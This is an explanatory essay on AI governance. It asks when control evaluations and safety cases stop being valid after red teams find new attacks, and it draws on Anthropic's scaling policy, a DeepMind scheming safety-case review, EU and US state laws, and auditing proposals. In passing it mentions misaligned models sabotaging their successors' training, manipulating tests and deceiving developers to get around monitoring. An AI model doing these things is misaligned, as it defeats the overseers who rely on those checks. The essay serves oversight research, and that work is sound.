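The focus on changes probably comes from traditional engineering. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, the argument for its safety is largely settled until the next design change or certification cycle. But some unexpected behaviour in AI systems emerges only in tests that resemble deployment, so people can learn something important about a system even when its design hasn't changed.

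### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats Anthropic has considered, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and how well they work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It includes all publicly released models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

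Control evaluations are most relevant to one of the policy's threats, sabotage by a misaligned model. Anthropic expects this threat to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It recommends that any leading developer make a strong argument that its models won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The argument may at first rest on what the models can't do, but later it will probably also need evidence about monitoring and restrictions, which a control evaluation can provide. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

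A Risk Report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes out six months later, readers may by then be relying on a description that is seven months old. Individual test results may be even older, because the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat every evaluation for each report.

Between reports, Anthropic's duties depend on what has happened:

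| Event | What the policy requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | A published analysis of the model's risks | On release |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed | A published analysis of the model's risks | Within 30 days |
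| Safeguards change noticeably from those in the last report | An account of the change | Usually in the next Risk Report |
| Somebody finds a new attack on unchanged safeguards | No separate analysis | None set |

The new attack may still appear in the next Risk Report, which has to discuss how effective the safeguards are. Under one provision, if Anthropic begins using a high-risk internal model between two reports, the second report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given anything noteworthy learned since. A powerful new attack would surely count. But this provision covers only decisions made between reports, and it takes effect when the next report is due. It would not apply if a January report had approved a deployment and a red team broke the deployment's safeguards in February.

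Anthropic's own experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

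Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers see an almost complete report, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them to attack the safeguards. They could therefore point out that a red team's search was too short, but they might not discover attacks that the team missed.

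No deployment stops automatically when a red team finds a new attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. In principle, continuing a deployment after its control estimate fell too far would have conflicted with that commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

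Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause. The response to a new attack would therefore usually depend on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

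### Why Anthropic stopped testing every three months

The policy's history shows that fixed deadlines can interfere with better testing. Anthropic (2026) recounts that the first version required it to evaluate its models every three months, and that it once finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out the models' abilities. The second version, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months because Anthropic had found that the shorter one pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness and better methods.

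The same trade-off applies to searching for attacks. A red team that must report every quarter may have time only to repeat its old attacks and try a few variants, which is close to a regression test. Two long searches a year could reveal more than four hurried ones, but a new attack might then go unnoticed for longer.

The 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model following its initial training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Read literally, the policy might never have required another assessment of an unchanged model, because such a model accumulates no improvements.

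### A search for attacks without a duty to review the estimate

Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks between reports by using red teams, paying outsiders who find them, and gathering intelligence about threats. In October 2024, it published plans for responding to new jailbreaks, which it described as non-binding. Staff would start on a repair and, if they couldn't finish it at once, adjust the model's instructions to reinforce the safety rules. They would also refer difficult cases to human reviewers, and retrain and test the filters against the new attack.

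Under these plans, a new attack triggers a repair even if the system hasn't changed, but the repaired system still needs a new safety estimate. A developer with a fast repair team could patch its system against dozens of attacks in six months without updating its last published risk assessment.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. The goal concerned the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

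Anthropic itself judged the result, and such goals don't bind it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company calls these goals ambitious but achievable and says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it.

If the new system is as good as Anthropic reports, it should find strong attacks sooner, so safety estimates based on earlier searches are more likely to fall. Under the policy, Anthropic decides what each discovery means for its latest Risk Report.

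This goal concerned attacks by users. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. Staff could search the same logs after finding a new attack on a control protocol.

### How long is DeepMind's safety case valid?

Google DeepMind assumes that its models' capabilities will stay below a dangerous level until the next regular test. A new attack on the safeguards would not change the capability result, even if the safeguards no longer worked.

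Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on the April 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming, or roughly four person-months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* addresses its recommendation on the validity period to reviewers, who would have to get the period and its justification from the developer.

They also ask for a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. This could work as a rule triggered by new knowledge, since testers may observe new behaviour in a model that hasn't changed. The equivalent for a control evaluation would be to state the attack success rate that would invalidate the case.

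A validity period also has to allow for review time. If a safety case were valid for six months from publication, a three-month review would use up half of that. The same six people could have finished in about three weeks if they had worked full time, so Anthropic's 30-day limit for outside comments is realistic only if reviewers can set aside most of their other work.

### What the laws add

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a rule about new attacks. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks. The chapter's examples include changes to the model and developments suggesting that the earlier risk assessment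 was materially inaccurate. If the accepted limit were 5%, a new attack that raised the success rate from 3% to 12% would seem to qualify as such a development, even if the system had not changed.

The company itself updates the report and sends it to the EU's AI Office. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

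The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, but makes an exception if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. This exception is reasonable for tests of what a model can do. But a new attack can undermine a control evaluation even if the model has not changed. Without a fixed date for an update, the company would have to notice this for itself.

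California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer revisits it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer could list new attacks among these criteria, but the law doesn't require it to.

SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer would therefore not have to report an attack that a red team found in a control evaluation as this type of incident, but might have to if a model used the same attack in real work. The exclusion avoids penalising companies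 for testing, but the state may hear about an attack only after a model has used it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Because these audits happen even when the system hasn't changed, they could reveal that an old control estimate no longer holds, but only if the auditors search for new attacks and don't just check that the developer followed its own procedures. Anthropic already commissions a check of its procedures about once a year under its own policy.

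In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines possible US legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which the law would regulate. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could learn of a new attack when the company's red team does, instead of months later in a report.

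### Audit findings that lapse

An auditor could also limit how long its findings remain valid. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information. They warn that a conclusion accurate at the time of an audit may become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid.

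They describe two ways to put this into practice. An auditor can give a finding an expiry date or issue a live certification, for which the company keeps an up-to-date record of the assumptions behind the finding. If something material changes, the certification is marked as doubtful or downgraded until the auditors review it. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes in advance, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

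Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of checks to match how quickly the thing being checked can change, so they don't propose a single validity period. Auditors might examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, further training or an incident would lead to a separate review, and software would continuously monitor a model's behaviour and settings for changes.

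All of these checks could miss a new attack. If a red team finds a better way past a monitor, the monitor's settings stay the same, so the monitoring software reports nothing. The governance review may be months away. Brundage and colleagues give the model version, the safety configuration and the way the model is deployed as examples of conditions for a certification, and a new attack changes none of these.

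Their general principle, that a finding should hold only while its assumptions do, applies beyond these examples. Whether a new attack puts a certification in doubt therefore depends on which assumptions the audit lists. Suppose an audit of a control protocol listed the assumption that no known attack strategy succeeds in more than 5% of runs. The discovery of an attack that succeeds in 12% of runs would immediately put the certification in doubt. If the audit listed only software versions and settings, the certification would formally remain valid despite the new attack.

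There is also no agreement yet on how large a change should count as material. Brundage and colleagues contrast this with financial auditing, which has thresholds for materiality. In a control evaluation, the accepted risk limit is a natural threshold. If the limit is 5%, a rise in the attack success rate from 3% to 12% is clearly material. A rise from 3% to 4.5% stays within the limit but uses three-quarters of the safety margin, so an auditor might reasonably want to know about it too.

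A certification can lapse only if the auditors know about the attack. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out significant deception. A company that didn't disclose a new attack might therefore keep its certification. Auditors can reduce this problem by searching for attacks themselves, as METR and Redwood Research did in their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring.

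A downgrade also doesn't stop a deployment unless the deployment is conditional on the certification. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include auditing in their purchasing rules. A contract could require a current certification, so a supplier that lost it would have to switch to a safer configuration or suspend the service.

### Does any rule state when its own claims lapse?

In June 2026, Zietsman claimed that no current AI governance instrument properly declares when it goes out of date. To meet Zietsman's standard, a document must name the events that end its validity, set a time limit that applies even if none of them occurs, and state who is responsible for starting a review.

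The evidence comes partly from 34 working documents that govern AI systems, such as the standing instructions given to AI agents. Five AI models scored the documents, and every one got zero for this requirement. Zietsman also surveyed published rules in nine regulated sectors, including aviation, healthcare and finance. The paper's discussion of these rules doesn't cover AI developers' own safety policies. Zietsman designed the scoring method and acknowledges that finding a gap with it doesn't show that the method is sound.

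Anthropic's policy contradicts a broad version of the claim. It sets a maximum interval between Risk Reports, lists events that require an earlier analysis, and makes one officer responsible for carrying out the policy. The EU code also uses both scheduled dates and triggering events.

Anthropic's policy doesn't provide for a Risk Report to lapse if the next one is late, or for a conclusion to lapse when a new attack contradicts it. The policy has no end date either. Anthropic calls it a living document, and revised it four times in the five months after the February 2026 rewrite. The EU code requires a company to update a report that new evidence has undermined, but doesn't treat the old report as void in the meantime.

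This distinction matters while a review is under way. Suppose a red team finds the 12% attack and the review takes six weeks. If the rules require only a review, the system may run for those six weeks at more than twice the accepted risk, unless somebody decides to stop it. If the estimate lapses on discovery, and permission to run the system depends on it, the developer has to restrict the system until it can make a new case. This stricter rule would also interrupt some deployments that later turned out to be safe enough.

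Zietsman's survey includes two older sets of rules that come close to stating when evidence lapses. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires a safety case to remain valid for as long as the system operates and to be revalidated when the operating context changes. The US Food and Drug Administration has makers of AI medical software define in advance which changes the software may undergo and what performance would require a new submission. Both mainly guard against changes to a system or its surroundings.

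Zietsman proposes, as a direction for research, a type of limit that fits new attacks better: a document becomes invalid when one of its basic assumptions stops being true. The example is ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Engineers can prove that its neural network gives the same answers as an approved table of manoeuvres. But the table assumes that sensors are perfect and other aircraft cooperate. If one doesn't cooperate, the assurance fails, even though the network still matches the table and nobody has changed either.

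Zietsman says that such limits would need a classification of assumptions, ways to monitor them, and thresholds for deciding when they have failed. A control evaluation already has a threshold, because its main assumption is that no attack strategy available to the model succeeds more often than the developer can accept. Monitoring that assumption is harder, because only a search for attacks can reveal that it is false. A rule that the estimate lapses when a red team finds a strong enough attack would therefore give developers a reason not to search. To prevent this, the rule could also make the estimate lapse after a stated period without a new search, and specify how much effort that search must involve.
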